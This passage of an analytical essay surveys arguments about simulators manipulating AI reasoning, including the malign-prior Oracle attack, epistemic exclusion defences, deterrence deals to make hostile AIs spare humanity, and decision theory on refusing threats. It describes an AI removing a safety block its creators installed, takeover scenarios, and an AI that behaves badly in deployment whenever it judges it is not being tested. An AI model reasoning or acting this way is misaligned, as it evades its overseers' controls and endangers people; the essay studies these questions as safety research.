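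The simulators don't have to reward or threaten the Oracle, because they control the very thing it is trying to predict. Suppose that in base reality the president would approve with probability 0.95 after a war and 0.10 after giving in. In the copies, the simulators change these figures to 0 and 1. If the Oracle's credence in being a copy is p, its forecast of approval is (1 − p) × 0.95 for war and p + (1 − p) × 0.10 for giving in. It favours giving in when

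p > (1 − p) × 0.85.

This is the earlier condition for yielding, p × g > (1 − p) × c, with g = 1 and c = 0.85. In the earlier examples, c rose with what the original stood to lose. For the Oracle, c is the difference between two probabilities, so it can't exceed 1 however much depends on the answer. With N copies and equal credence, the condition becomes N > 0.85, so a single copy is enough.

If simulators disagree about what they want, the Oracle in effect counts the copies on each side. Suppose simulators who favour the aliens run 500,001 copies and those who favour humanity run 499,999. The lead of two copies exceeds 0.85, so the Oracle recommends giving in.

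The Oracle's doubt that it is in a rigged simulation protects it better than high stakes do. The attack in this example works only if p is above 0.46, so an Oracle that sees only a one in ten chance of this still gives good advice. The Oracle is easier to manipulate when the answers have similar real chances of approval. If those chances differed by only 0.05, it would give the wrong answer once p passed about 0.048.

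People who rely on the Oracle may reasonably assign different odds than it does. In the story, a farmer whose planet goes to the aliens objects that nobody would simulate his life in detail just to influence an Oracle, so he is more likely to be in base reality or in a full simulation with some other purpose. The Oracle replies that this would be a valid point if he existed. Matolcsi thinks making the Oracle assume everyone else exists would not solve the problem, because simulating all of humanity on Earth would still take few resources compared with those in the future of a universe. He proposes weighing decisions by their stakes instead.

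Some readers doubted that the Oracle could discover the simulators' values. Computing power helps with almost any goal, so running simulations reveals little about what someone wants. Matolcsi replies that a superintelligence could learn at least something about the simulators' values, and that if the Oracle only compares numbers, a slight imbalance is enough to decide its choice. He also thinks that all simulators would like humanity to hand power to an AI that works out what the likely simulators want and then serves them.

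Another reader argued that the Oracle is defective, because it predicts well in simulated worlds and terribly in the real one. Matolcsi agrees that ordinary training wouldn't produce an AI that reports its honest expectations in this way, and he doesn't think the story is very relevant in the near term.

### Copies that are easy to describe

An infinite universe could contain infinitely many originals and copies, so the Oracle can't weight them by counting. It can use a simplicity prior instead. A program that generates the Oracle's observations can describe a universe and then add a pointer, a kind of address for the observer within it. The longer the pointer, the less weight the observer gets.

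If an attacker runs N copies and each needs a pointer of ℓ bits, their combined weight is proportional to

N × 2^(−ℓ) = 2^(−(ℓ − log₂ N)).

A million copies therefore have about the same weight as one copy with a pointer 20 bits shorter, and for a trillion copies the difference is about 40 bits. The attacker can run many copies in ordinary places or a few in places that are very easy to describe. Matolcsi gives the example of the coldest spot in the history of the universe, which he believes humans created in an experiment. A short program could identify that spot and then give a distance and a time from it, so a simulator could give its copy more weight by running it nearby. Matolcsi finds it strange that being near such a landmark should make a moment count for more.

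Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument*, calls the target's universe Predictoria and the attackers' universe Adversaria. He quotes a comparison by Wei Dai in which both universes have the same laws of physics. The program for the original and the program for a copy both contain those laws. The first also contains Predictoria's starting state and a pointer to the right planet, while the second contains Adversaria's starting state and a pointer to the simulation. The second program doesn't have to describe the simulators or their computers, because they develop as the universe runs. The two programs are therefore about equally long, and Adversaria can run a trillion copies.

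If Adversaria has different laws, its program must include them too, but they may not take many bits. Xu estimates that 10 to 1,000 bytes could specify a universe that produces agents with preferences. He bases this on Conway's Game of Life, a simple set of rules under which patterns on a grid can grow and reproduce. By comparison, he thinks it takes about a million bytes to specify an important decision that someone makes using a particular version of the prior.

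Wyeth thinks a program for Adversaria may also need fewer bits for the pointer. Under the prior, observations could come from the inside of a star or from a cloud of dust, so a program for Predictoria has to specify that they come from a decision-maker's sensors. Adversaria's inhabitants would simulate only decision-makers, so a program that describes those inhabitants already contains most of this information. A review posted below Xu's article gives the example of a being that wizards have summoned to save their world. The being wonders why it is the "Holy One" and not a milkmaid or a random clump of seawater. The laws of the wizards' world don't explain this, but it would make sense if simulators had a special interest in the Holy One.

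Wyeth used to think that the prior was correct, so if it gave weight to hostile simulators, people should too. He now thinks it is flawed because a system that predicts with it doesn't expect to be running on a computer inside the world it is predicting. Evidence that it was would be unexpected, and the system might accept a strange explanation for it. The review attributes the problem to the same flaw and concludes that a robust defence probably has to remove it.

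This diagnosis is compatible with Yudkowsky's, even though he lists naturalised induction, the kind of reasoning that lacks this blind spot, among the conditions for a successful attack. An AI that knows it runs on a computer doesn't need simulators to explain why its observations come from one, so the attackers lose the advantage of a shorter pointer. But it can still work out that a million other computers may be running copies of it. Removing the blind spot would therefore help against a few easily described copies, but much less against many ordinary ones.

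In *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument*, the blogger nostalgebraist doubts that the attackers could carry out their plan. Nobody can calculate the Solomonoff prior exactly, so the attackers could not work out how to use their influence over it. They could understand a practical approximation, but any approximation that people could use would favour programs that finish quickly. A program that has to run a whole universe to reach one simulation is very slow, so the attackers would have little influence over the approximation.

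One reply compares the attackers to one of ten experts advising a government. The expert can guess how officials decide whom to trust, and exploit it, without building a replica of the government. nostalgebraist answers that a small departure from an ideal sometimes changes the result completely. Engineers who ignore the thin layer of air next to a wing, for instance, will be badly wrong about the forces on it. This seems a strong objection to the version based on the simplicity prior. It is a weaker objection to the Oracle story, because Matolcsi can appeal instead to simulators in universes like ours who run more copies, and the Oracle only needs a reasonable guess about them.

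The choice of programming language matters too. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) contrasts Solomonoff's proposal with the established Bayesian view that every prior expresses assumptions nobody can justify absolutely. If that view is right, an AI's designers have to choose a language, and their choice could make the description of Adversaria short or long. Xu expects attackers to concentrate on targets whose language favours the attack, which he guesses might be between one in a million and one in a billion of all targets. He suggests letting very precise historical data determine the language, so that attackers would need a computationally demanding simulation of that history to predict the language.

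### Whether the AI would learn that it is not simulated

If simulators intervene after important decisions, an AI that makes such decisions and sees nothing unusual has evidence that it is not in a simulation. In 2015, Paul Christiano and Yudkowsky debated whether this evidence would protect it. In *We can imagine two regimes*, Christiano (2015) distinguished a weak form of the problem from a strong one.

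In the weak form, the AI makes a small number of mistakes because of its beliefs about simulations, and its operators limit the damage by correcting them. Christiano still considers this a very hard engineering problem, because a few mistakes must never be able to cause a disaster. All of the AI's prediction systems could make the same mistake at once and keep making it until a person stepped in. In the strong form, the AI is about 99.999 per cent sure that it is in a simulation and could make tens of thousands of mistakes. Christiano regards this as a failure of learning, because the AI should learn that it is not in a simulation after a hundred predictions that it is in one have turned out wrong.

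How fast the AI learns whether it is in a simulation depends on how often it expects simulators to intervene. Let h be the probability that they intervene after any one decision. Each uneventful decision then multiplies the AI's odds of being in a simulation by 1 − h. If its credence that it is in a simulation starts at 99.999 per cent, the odds are about 100,000 to 1. With h at one half, 17 uneventful decisions bring the odds below even, but with h at one in a thousand, it takes about 11,500. If the simulators are waiting for one particular decision, h is zero until then, so the AI learns nothing before making it.

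Wyeth expects the AI to learn eventually. He thinks the moments worth attacking have short descriptions, and because there are only so many short descriptions, such moments must become rarer over time. But he admits that the fear of intervention could influence the AI for many years, especially around important decisions. Wei Dai points out that simulators can stop a copy soon after intervening and use the computing power to start a new one with an uneventful past. The number of copies that had seen nothing unusual would then stay the same, so the AI's own uneventful past would not be evidence that it isn't one of them.

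Christiano also rejects the equal credence that makes the AI so confident, and thinks that calling the resulting beliefs "true" or "false" presupposes too much philosophy. AIXI, a theoretical agent that uses the Solomonoff prior, does not reason this way. Some of the programs it considers predict as if the simulation argument were wrong, and a few of those are quite short. These short programs keep some weight however many copies an attacker makes, which limits how confident AIXI can become.

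Such a limit would help an AI that weighs its stakes. If its credence in being a copy could never exceed 99.999 per cent, it would refuse any demand that would make the original lose more than about 100,000 times what a copy would gain. The limit wouldn't help Matolcsi's Oracle, because its c never exceeds 1.

Yudkowsky asked whether the AI's belief is an error. If the attack works only if the AI correctly predicts that distant superintelligences are making millions of copies, he expects them to make millions. The belief would then be true, so a safeguard that removes only false beliefs would fail. He concludes that an AI's design has to be safe even if a million copies really exist and the AI can't tell itself apart from them.

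The way training works lends some support to Christiano's view. Training on real outcomes should favour predictors that ignore simulators, because no simulator ever intervenes in base reality. But it would equally favour a predictor that expects simulators to intervene only at some important decision that hasn't come up yet. The two predictors make identical predictions until that decision arrives, so performance in training can't show which one the AI has learned.

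### Proposed defences

Yudkowsky mainly recommends keeping AIs from thinking about distant superintelligences at all. An AI that never models them can't conclude that they are simulating it. He makes an exception only for what he calls a full-scale autonomous Sovereign, an AI that acts in the world on its own judgement.

*Epistemic exclusion*, an entry on Arbital, the reference site where Yudkowsky published his argument, defines this kind of restriction more generally as preventing an AI from modelling some part of reality, and ideally from wanting to. According to the entry, nobody has investigated how to make such a restriction last once the AI reflects on itself, and it is hard to remove one subject cleanly because facts are connected. An AI that knows about stars, evolution and computers already has most of what it needs to work out that distant superintelligences might exist. According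 to the review below Xu's article, relying on an AI's inability to reason about simulators is also very dangerous because it stops working when the AI becomes more capable.

*For Limited Superintelligences, Epistemic Exclusion is Harder than Robustness to Logical Exploitation* argues that the AI would remove the block itself. The post imagines an AI that wants to help humanity and is already slightly smarter than its creators. It reads Vernor Vinge's story *True Names*, in which hackers hunt an opponent whose delayed messages suggest he may not be on Earth. The AI starts to wonder who its own creators really are, then notices that its thinking stops whenever it tries to consider distant superintelligences.

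The block looks like a well-meant precaution by the AI's creators, but alien superintelligences that had already captured the AI and were posing as its creators would want one too. Because the AI cares about its real creators, it feels obliged to rule out such a capture, and it can do so only by removing the block. Its creators' work on the block is then wasted, and the AI has to develop its own defences. The post recommends giving as much care to those defences as to the rest of the AI's alignment, but acknowledges having no method for doing so.

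The post offers only this one example and acknowledges obvious objections to generalising from it. The AI has to be able to change its own thinking and notice the block, and the block must not stop it from wondering where the block came from. A broader block might prevent the AI from wondering about this, but it would also cut the AI off from more of what it needs to know.

Yudkowsky's second defence is a check that depends on a direct sense event, meaning a particular input to the AI. He is wary of designs in which the AI's beliefs about its environment are enough to cause a catastrophe. If a particular signal makes the AI stop, its operators can send that signal whatever the AI believes about who is sending it, and a distant superintelligence can't prevent them. But the operators have to notice that something is wrong, and in Matolcsi's story they would have little reason to send the signal,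 because the Oracle's bad advice looks like an ordinary forecast. Yudkowsky also hopes for alarms that go off when an AI starts imagining how distant superintelligences might hack it, which could catch the Oracle before it gave its answer.

In the discussion below Xu's article, one commenter suggested that an AI could pause and consult its supervisor whenever a plan looked good in some respects and terrible in others. The reply was that an AI that paused over every small conflict would never do anything. If it ignored conflicts below some threshold, the simulation hypotheses could still control its decision, because an AI with the blind spot would find them so much more probable that the conflict would seem small.

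In *Vanessa Kosoy's Shortform*, Kosoy suggests that designers might be able to give an AI an "atheist prior" that excludes simulation hypotheses, though she thinks this could be very difficult in practice. The designers would first have to study which civilisations are likely to exist and what resources those civilisations would have. Kosoy warns that this knowledge could be dangerous, and that people who acquired it would need to commit in advance to refusing blackmail from potential simulators.

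## The view that the same method could restrain a hostile AI

If simulators can sway an AI they never meet, people might use the same method to protect themselves from a hostile AI. In the blog posts that led up to *Adam Elga on deterrence*, Nelson imagined a rogue AI that nobody could control and asked what might still persuade it to let people live. The AI would have to think it might be in a simulation run by a powerful friend of humanity, who would reward it for treating people well and punish it for treating them badly. Nelson admitted that neither he nor his readers would ever accept such an argument, but he thought an AI might.

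### Nelson's coin toss

Nelson develops the plan through a puzzle. Alice and Bob each offer to build a friendly AI, one that serves people's interests. Alice would succeed and Bob would build a hostile AI by mistake, but nobody can tell which is which until it is too late. Choosing between them by coin toss gives humanity an even chance of getting the friendly AI, and Nelson asks how humanity could improve those odds.

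Bob's AI would be a version of AIXI that considers only programs below a certain length and running time. It would try to keep its reward signal at 1 rather than 0 for as long as possible. If it ignores people's interests, it tricks them into building robots that hold down its reward button, then jails or kills the people so that they can't dismantle the robots. Nelson sets the value of this outcome to the AI at 1. The AI could instead build the robots but leave people reasonably free wherever that was safe for it. Nelson calls this the "Grudgingly Friendly Outcome" and sets its value at 0.999.

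Before the toss, Alice announces that if she wins, her friendly AI will build the hostile AI that Bob would have built, give it the observations it would have had if Bob had won, and shut it off unless it chooses the grudgingly friendly outcome. Bob makes the same announcement if necessary. The hostile AI therefore comes into existence whoever wins, as the original if Bob does and as a copy if Alice does. It makes the same choice in both cases because its inputs are the same.

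Let p be the hostile AI's credence that Alice won. Ignoring people's interests is worth 1 − p to it, because it gets 1 if Bob won and nothing if Alice won. Sparing people is worth 0.999 either way, so it should spare them when p is above 0.001. The yield condition gives the same answer with g = 0.999 and c = 0.001. One copy is enough because the copy has much more to lose than the original.

AIXI calculates p from the lengths of programs. The program in which Alice won and the one in which Bob won contain the same laws of physics and the same history up to the toss. They differ mainly in how they locate the hostile AI, which is the first powerful AI built if Bob won and the second if Alice won. Odds of 1 to 999 correspond to a difference of about 10 bits, so the AI spares people if Alice's program is less than about 10 bits longer than Bob's. If picking out the second AI takes three more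 bits than picking out the first, p is 1/9, or about 11 per cent, more than a hundred times what the plan needs.

The hostile AI must also be able to predict Alice's AI. This version of AIXI treats any future it can't compute as one with no reward, so if it couldn't predict Alice's AI, it would ignore the case in which Alice won and act as though Bob had won. Nelson notes that this depends on the scale of the rewards. If they ran from −1 to 0, the AI would seek out futures it couldn't compute.

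He also compares the deterrent with ordinary testing. If a hostile AI can't imagine that it is in a simulation, its makers can put it in one and watch what it does. If it readily imagines this, the deterrent may work instead. For AIs in between, both methods might work, or neither.

In the real world, uncertainty about whether humanity will manage to build a friendly AI takes the place of the coin. People would promise now that if they succeed, they will simulate the hostile AIs they might have built. Nelson realised that a later AI could design a better promise than he could, so he also proposed an "Open Promise". After succeeding, people would ask their AI which promise would have helped most, then keep it as though they had made it beforehand. The promise could use no more than about a hundred-thousandth of their resources and could not require anything they thought blatantly unethical.

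### Nelson's own doubts

Nelson listed six ways an AI could be immune to the plan. It might destroy the world before it considered whether it was in a simulation, or imperfect reasoning might lead it to dismiss the idea. Its makers might give it an axiom that its world is real, or it might evolve one that proved useful. It might run many simulated copies of itself. Its goals might refer to things outside any simulation, or forbid it to let anyone manipulate it.

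He considered the AI irrational in the first four cases, because AIs in its position would achieve more on average if they took seriously the possibility that they were in a simulation. He thought the plan would probably fail but might still be worth trying, given what was at stake.

Nelson's updated list, *Things that could go wrong (version 2)* (2012), covers the simulators in more detail. They might not bother to run the simulations, even if doing so took few resources. A hostile AI might escape from its simulation and cause a catastrophe, or the ethical rules of the time might forbid creating such a mind. Survivors might also lose interest in their old promise, or keep a vague one in whatever way was easiest. In that case, endorsing the plan today would not make the simulations more likely.

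The list also includes the problem that people may offer the AI too little. Suppose an AI values resources in proportion to their amount, and even the smallest change to its plans would use up some minimum amount of resources or carry some minimum risk. If people are not willing to offer more than enough to make up for that minimum, the AI has no reason to accept a deal.

### Restraint without a particular simulator

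Bostrom's version, anthropic capture, doesn't depend on a promise. *Superintelligence 13*, a reading group's summary of a chapter of his book, lists it among the ways to limit what an AI can do, along with isolating it and restricting its information. Bostrom applies his simulation argument to early superintelligences, which would take little computation to simulate because they use only a small fraction of one planet's resources. Such an AI might cooperate with its makers because it expects simulators to reward this, even if no simulator exists and it could take over the world.

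Bostrom thinks the effect depends on the AI's goals. An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible may largely ignore the possibility that it is in a simulation, because it could make far more paperclips in base reality. An AI that wants only forty-five virtual paperclips could get all of them inside a simulation, so it has reason to care what simulators reward.

He also describes an AI that values secret number sequences, which its makers hand out as rewards. The first sequence gives it 99 per cent of the greatest satisfaction it can have, and the second gives it 99 per cent of what remains. If the AI can count on two sequences for cooperating, and expects simulators to give a rebellious copy none, then rebelling could gain the original at most 0.01 per cent of its greatest possible satisfaction but would cost a copy 99.99 per cent. The AI should therefore cooperate if it thinks the probability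 that it is a copy is above 0.01 per cent.

Nelson's plan works only if the AI believes that humanity could have built a friendly AI able to simulate it. Turchin's *Message to Any Future AI* (2021), addressed to any AI that reads it early in its development, tries to remove this weakness by arguing that a friendly AI anywhere in the universe could run the test. With a galaxy's resources, a friendly AI could make billions of copies of every plausible hostile AI. Turchin asks a hostile AI to use only a millionth of its resources to act kindly. If it controlled a galaxy, that would still give humanity the energy of 100,000 stars. He expects the friendly AI to commit more resources than the hostile one, because the friendly AI would lose most of what it cares about wherever people died.

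Turchin also suggests telling the AI that it may be in nested simulations with an unknown number of levels. An AI that broke out of one level then couldn't be sure that nobody was still watching. One objection is that speculative reasons for sparing people might be balanced by equally speculative reasons for killing them. Turchin replies that the AI can kill people later if it finds a good reason, but can't undo killing them.

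This is a good argument for waiting if the AI loses little by it, but an AI in a race with rivals may lose more. Allowing the simulator to be anywhere also has the drawback that the AI knows less about what the simulator wants. Turchin estimates that publishing his message raises humanity's chances of survival by about 1 per cent.

### Ten planets for one

Yudkowsky argues in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024) that leaving people alone would use very little of a superintelligence's resources, but that this doesn't give it a reason to do so. About 4.5 × 10^(−10) of the Sun's light reaches Earth. He compares asking a superintelligence that has enclosed the Sun to let this light through with asking Bernard Arnault for $77 of his $170 billion, which Arnault would refuse.

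In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Matolcsi proposes that if humanity builds a friendly superintelligence and spreads through the universe, it should use a small part of its resources to simulate societies that are about to build powerful AI. Humanity's descendants would let hostile AIs take over in these simulations and watch what the AIs did. If computer simulations weren't convincing enough, they could use real planets under an artificial sky.

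To earn the reward, an AI has to prevent anyone from building another dangerous AI and otherwise leave people unharmed. It then has to change its own code so that it will never harm them and will let them live freely on Earth for at least a billion years. It may interfere only as much as needed to keep them from wiping themselves out. After that, it can try to conquer the rest of the universe. If it does all this in a simulation, the simulators reveal themselves and give it ten planets in the real universe. If it doesn't, they stop it, and the best it can expect is a computer to run on.

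The AI has to change its code before it becomes smart enough to tell whether it is in a simulation, and it loses the reward if it tries to find out first. A young AI might think there is a 50 per cent chance that it is a copy. By sparing Earth, it would then gain 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 1 = 4.5 planets on average. Once it has spread to thousands of stars, it may think that nobody would simulate so large a world, and may lower that chance to 1 per cent. It would now lose about 0.9 planets on average by sparing Earth, but the earlier change to its code still binds it.

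Matolcsi would reduce the AI's reward in proportion to the number of people it killed while taking over, but would still give it two planets if it permanently left some people alive and free. He would give it up to ten more for improvements to Earth that its inhabitants didn't mind. The AI would only have to predict what the simulators will reward, much as it predicted in training which answers people would approve of, so it wouldn't need a full account of human values.

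The deductions would do little to prevent deaths during the takeover. An AI that hoped to win the whole universe would accept losing a few planets if using weapons of mass destruction made it more likely to defeat its rivals.

### Why the simulators pay more than the AI gives up

Soares argues that simulators can't get more from an AI than they are willing to give it. He considers a plan in which the AI hands over half the universe, and people use that half to run copies and reward them with 1 per cent of the universe. The AI would refuse, because agreeing would leave it with 51 per cent of the universe instead of all of it. Running more copies doesn't help, because the reward comes out of what the AI gave up. Matolcsi agrees, which is why he asks for only one planet and would compensate the AI for it in the worlds where humanity succeeds.

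The yield condition shows what this costs. Let q be the probability that humanity succeeds. If it succeeds, it runs N copies and pays each of them g planets. If it fails, the original takes over, and sparing people costs it c planets. Suppose the AI weighs success and failure by their probabilities and by how many AIs would be in its position. Its odds of being a copy are then qN to 1 − q, and it yields when

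q × N × g > (1 − q) × c.

The left side is what the simulators give the AI on average, counting the worlds where humanity fails and gives nothing. The right side is what the AI gives up on average. An AI that values every planet equally therefore agrees only if the left side is larger. If humanity has an even chance of success, it has to offer more than one planet in total for each planet it wants spared. If its chance is one in ten, it has to offer more than nine, and if its chance is one in a thousand, more than 999. Soares thinks the true probability may be far lower than people's uncertainty suggests, in which case humanity would have to offer even more.

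This is still a good deal for people who value one inhabited Earth more than ten extra planets in a universe they already own. Matolcsi says he does, because he doesn't want his friends and their children to die. He accepts that it is a bad deal for total utilitarians, who want to fill every planet with as much happiness as possible.

Soares also says that the number of copies makes no difference by itself, and the condition supports him, since it depends only on the total N × g. A million copies with ten planets each have the same effect as one copy with ten million planets. Matolcsi accepts this for an ideal reasoner, but would still run many copies in case the first AI to take over reasons more like a person.

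Spreading the reward across many copies could backfire, though. Under the self-sampling assumption, the AI's credence in being a copy stays at q however many copies humanity runs. If q is one in a thousand and each copy gets ten planets, the AI would expect to gain 0.01 planets and lose 0.999, so it would refuse. If humanity instead gave a single copy ten million planets, the AI would expect to gain 10,000 and would accept under either assumption.

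Soares also objects that nothing guarantees simulators will reward kindness to humans. They might just as well reward an AI for pursuing its own goals well, or for filling the universe with corkscrews. Matolcsi replies that an AI would consider who would want to simulate Earth at this moment, and that humanity's descendants are an obvious answer. He hopes a future AI will read his post and take it as evidence that people like him would keep the promise.

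The offer can work even if the AI has considerable doubt on this point. If the AI is 90 per cent sure that it is in a simulation, and it loses nothing by sparing people in the other kinds of simulation, only about 1.1 per cent of the simulations need to offer the ten planets. The calculation changes if rival simulators reward the AI for killing people.

Some of Matolcsi's readers doubted that he could bind his future self. One compared the promise to a child's vow to spend all his money on comic books and action figures if he ever became rich. Matolcsi answered that an adult might well keep a vow to spend a hundred-millionth of his money that way. The reader replied that even this fraction could matter a lot to future utilitarians, who would always have a good use for more resources. Another reader suggested that a young AI would put the chance of receiving the planets at one half. The promise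 of ten planets would then be worth five, and the AI would accept once it put the probability that it was a copy above 1/6.

### Goals that make an AI open to the offer

Matolcsi's offer can influence even some AIs whose goals concern only base reality, because the reward is planets outside the simulation. These AIs must still believe that the simulators can and will give them the planets.

An AI with diminishing returns should accept the trade at a much lower credence that it is a copy. Suppose an AI values the square root of the number of planets it controls. If it controls 10^20 planets in base reality, giving up one lowers its utility by about 5 × 10^(−11). A copy that controls none gains about 3.2 from receiving ten. The AI should therefore accept even if its credence in being a copy is only a few parts in a hundred billion.

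Matolcsi would ask more of an AI that only wants to survive or finish some limited task. It would have to hand power to a new AI that serves humanity, with a safeguard that protects the old one. In the simulations, he would guarantee the survival of an AI that did this. An AI that merely spared people would have a 50 per cent chance of survival, and one that harmed them unnecessarily would have at most 25 per cent.

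Suppose such an AI thinks that in base reality it would survive with probability 0.999 if it kept power and 0.99 if it handed power over. Handing over power, instead of merely sparing people, lowers the original's chance of survival by 0.009 and raises a copy's by 0.5. The AI should hand over power once its credence in being a copy passes about 1.8 per cent. The simulators gain a whole universe in the worlds where humanity failed, and pay only for the computers that keep the copies running.

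The number of copies matters for this AI because nobody can offer a copy more than certain survival. If humanity had a one in a thousand chance of success, one copy would not be enough, but about 20 would be, provided the AI weighs each case by the number of AIs in its position. Matolcsi suggests that the AI might get around this by conquering the universe and then simulating its own early life many times, letting every copy survive. Even then, he thinks, it would have reason to spare Earth, because it would give up so little by doing so.

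These terms could give an AI a reason to attempt a takeover just to hand power back. Matolcsi would therefore give at least as large a reward to an AI that could have schemed but let people correct its values as to one that took over and surrendered. His simulators would save a copy of the AI from before the correction and revive it later.

Other goals make a deal harder to reach. If an AI wanted to use its ten planets for something terrible, the simulators would have to offer it a substitute. Matolcsi suggests that an AI that loves hunting foxes might accept thirty planets of robot foxes instead of ten planets of real ones. He admits that some AIs might accept no compromise that people could tolerate.

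### The cost of delay

An AI that spares Earth may lose more than one planet, because sparing it could delay space colonisation. The fastest way to begin might be to turn the whole Earth into a factory, which would make it uninhabitable. Matolcsi cites the philosopher Toby Ord's calculation that each year of delay puts three more galaxies permanently out of reach, or about one part in five billion of the reachable universe. If alien civilisations are also expanding, Matolcsi estimates the loss at no more than one part in a hundred million a year.

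He thinks humanity would offer one part in ten million, because enough people would want to save their families. By Ord's figure, this is 500 times the loss from a year's delay, so it would make up for that delay if humanity's chance of success were above about 0.2 per cent. If there are expanding aliens, the offer could be only ten times the loss, and humanity's chance would have to be above 9 per cent. A longer delay would raise these thresholds. But sparing people might not delay the AI by a full year, since it could build its factories on Mars, or might want time to check its own successors before sending them to distant galaxies.

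### Obligations to the copies

The plan requires people to create minds that may be able to suffer. Matolcsi proposes that everyone in the simulations should end up glad to exist. He would prefer the simulated people to be unconscious imitations, or characters that volunteers control from outside. If the AI would notice the difference, the simulators would have to create conscious people and give them an afterlife good enough to make up for their suffering.

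The simulated AI has to be conscious rather than an imitation. If people refused on principle to simulate conscious AIs, a conscious AI would know that it was in base reality and had nothing to gain from sparing people. Matolcsi would therefore treat even uncooperative copies well. He also doesn't want to threaten any copies, partly because an AI might refuse as a policy to give in to threats. Nelson would switch uncooperative copies off, and Turchin would let them expect the worst outcome by their own standards.

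Matolcsi's rule of kindness to the copies also leaves a gap in the plan. An AI that found its existence a constant misery could infer that simulators who followed the rule would never have created it, so it was not in a simulation and was free to kill everyone. He considers such an AI unlikely and would rather accept the risk than break the rule. He adds that if a simulated AI tried to build a miserable mind to see whether anyone intervened, the simulators would stop it before it succeeded.

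## The view that the target should refuse as a matter of policy

Yudkowsky replied to Armstrong that he always presses the reset button in situations like this, so he will never find himself in one. An AI that can copy its keeper's mind can also foresee that he would press the button, so it has nothing to gain by making the threat.

Wei Dai, who invented the decision theory most often used to defend this reply, pointed out that the AI might already have tortured the copies by the time it speaks. Pressing the reset button quickly would then save nobody. Yudkowsky clarified that he was relying on the AI's ability to foresee his policy, not on his speed. Another reader noted that the AI could instead threaten to copy people who resemble the keeper but would not press the reset button. The keeper would have little reason to fear being one of them, so this threat would work only through the keeper's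 compassion for them.

Wanting this policy before any threat arrives makes obvious sense, but it is less clear why the target should stick to it afterwards, when they may be one of a million copies about to be tortured. The case for refusing therefore needs a theory in which what seemed best before the threat still counts after it.

### Updateless decision theory

In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai (2009) asks what an AI's decision algorithm should output for a given input, which includes all of the AI's memories and observations. If the same algorithm runs on the same input in several places, it gives the same output in each. Dai therefore has the AI consider every program that might describe the universe, find each point where the program runs the algorithm on that input, and choose the output with the best expected result overall.

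The theory is called updateless because the AI doesn't change the weights it gives to possible universes when it observes something. In a later version, which McAllister (2011) sets out in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, the AI chooses its whole policy at once. For each policy f, it calculates

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E),

where the sum runs over possible histories E, M(f, E) is the probability it gives to E if it follows f, and U(E) is the value of E. It picks the policy with the highest total, and its observations then only tell it which part of the policy to apply.

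Dai illustrates the theory with a problem called counterfactual mugging. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the AI for $100. If it lands tails, the predictor gives the AI $10,000, but only if it predicts that the AI would have paid after heads. Once the AI has seen heads, paying gains it nothing. But a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = $4,950 on average, so an updateless AI pays. According to *Updateless Decision Theory*, a reference entry on the subject, agents that follow either of the two most common decision theories refuse to pay after heads, although they would have favoured agreeing to pay before the toss. This conflict gives such an AI a reason to rewrite itself.

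In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) defend a closely related theory with a case more like the keeper's. An agent sees two transparent boxes, one holding $1,000 and the other $1 million. A predictor that is right 99 per cent of the time filled the second box only if it expected the agent to leave the $1,000 behind. Yudkowsky and Soares think the agent should take only the million rather than both. Agents with that policy get about $990,000 on average, while those who would take both get at most about $11,000 because they usually find the second box empty. The threat is like the full box because the keeper would probably not be seeing it if the AI had predicted a different response.

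### When an updateless target yields

Updateless decision theory doesn't always recommend refusing. Suppose the simulator will run a million copies whatever the target's policy is, and will punish those that refuse. If the target yields, each copy gains 1 and the original loses 500,000. In total, yielding is better than refusing by 1,000,000 − 500,000 = 500,000, so the target yields. If the original would instead lose a billion, yielding is worse by 999 million, so the target refuses.

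The total, N × g − c, gives the same yield condition as before, but the target reaches it without assigning any credence to being a copy. The target needs only w, the weight it gives to a copy's fate, which is 1 in this calculation.

Now suppose the simulator predicts the target's policy and runs the copies only if it expects the target to yield, and that a copy that escapes punishment is no better or worse off than if it had never existed. If the target's policy is to yield, all the copies escape punishment and the original loses 500,000. If its policy is to refuse, the simulator runs no copies and the original loses nothing. Refusing is now better by 500,000, and the simulator can't change this by threatening more copies or worse torture.

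A real simulator might sometimes attack a target that refuses, either by mistake or because it doesn't care about the target's policy. Let a be the probability that it attacks a target whose policy is to yield, and b the probability that it attacks one whose policy is to refuse. Yielding costs a × c on average, and refusing costs b × N × g. Refusing is therefore better when

b/a < c/(N × g).

With a million copies, the right-hand side is 0.5, so refusing is better if it cuts the chance of an attack by more than half. With a billion copies, refusing has to cut that chance to less than one two-thousandth of what it would otherwise be. A policy of refusing every threat, however large, is therefore best only if simulators never attack those who refuse.

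The simulator may also need to run a copy to make its prediction. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) considers this possibility in Newcomb's problem, where the box that may hold $1 million is opaque. If the predictor works by simulating the participant's thoughts, someone facing the choice is equally likely to be real or simulated. Taking only the opaque box costs them $1,000 if they are real, but gets the real participant $1 million if they are simulated. The average gain is $499,500, so even causal decision theory, which judges acts only by their effects, recommends taking one box.

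The same reasoning can support refusing a threat. Suppose Armstrong's AI first runs one test copy and makes the other copies only if that one yields. If every version of the keeper refuses, the test copy is the only one that hears the threat. By refusing, it risks at most its own punishment and prevents the attack on the original. A keeper who reasons causally, expects the other versions to refuse and cares what happens to them should therefore refuse too.

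Ordinary safety testing is closer to the case in which the copies exist whatever the target does. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) models an AI that can't tell whether it is in a test or in real use. If it behaves badly in a test, the game ends and it gets nothing. Suppose the AI always faces n tests before real use, where behaving well is worth 1 to it and behaving badly is worth 5. If it behaves badly with probability x each time, its expected value is

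(1 − x)^n × (1 + 4x).

The AI does best by behaving badly three-eighths of the time if there is one test, and by always behaving well if there are four or more. This matches the yield condition, since each copy has 1 to lose and the original gives up 4 by behaving well. An updateless AI would therefore behave well given enough tests, because its developers would run them whatever its policy was.

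### Whether it is too late to refuse

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz argues that refusing makes no sense once the threat has arrived. He imagines someone who can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1 and knows that nothing similar will ever happen again. The blackmailer is very good at predicting who will pay, but not perfect. Yudkowsky and Soares would have the victim refuse, because people who refuse are rarely blackmailed. Schwarz replies that this victim is already being blackmailed and can't choose not to be.

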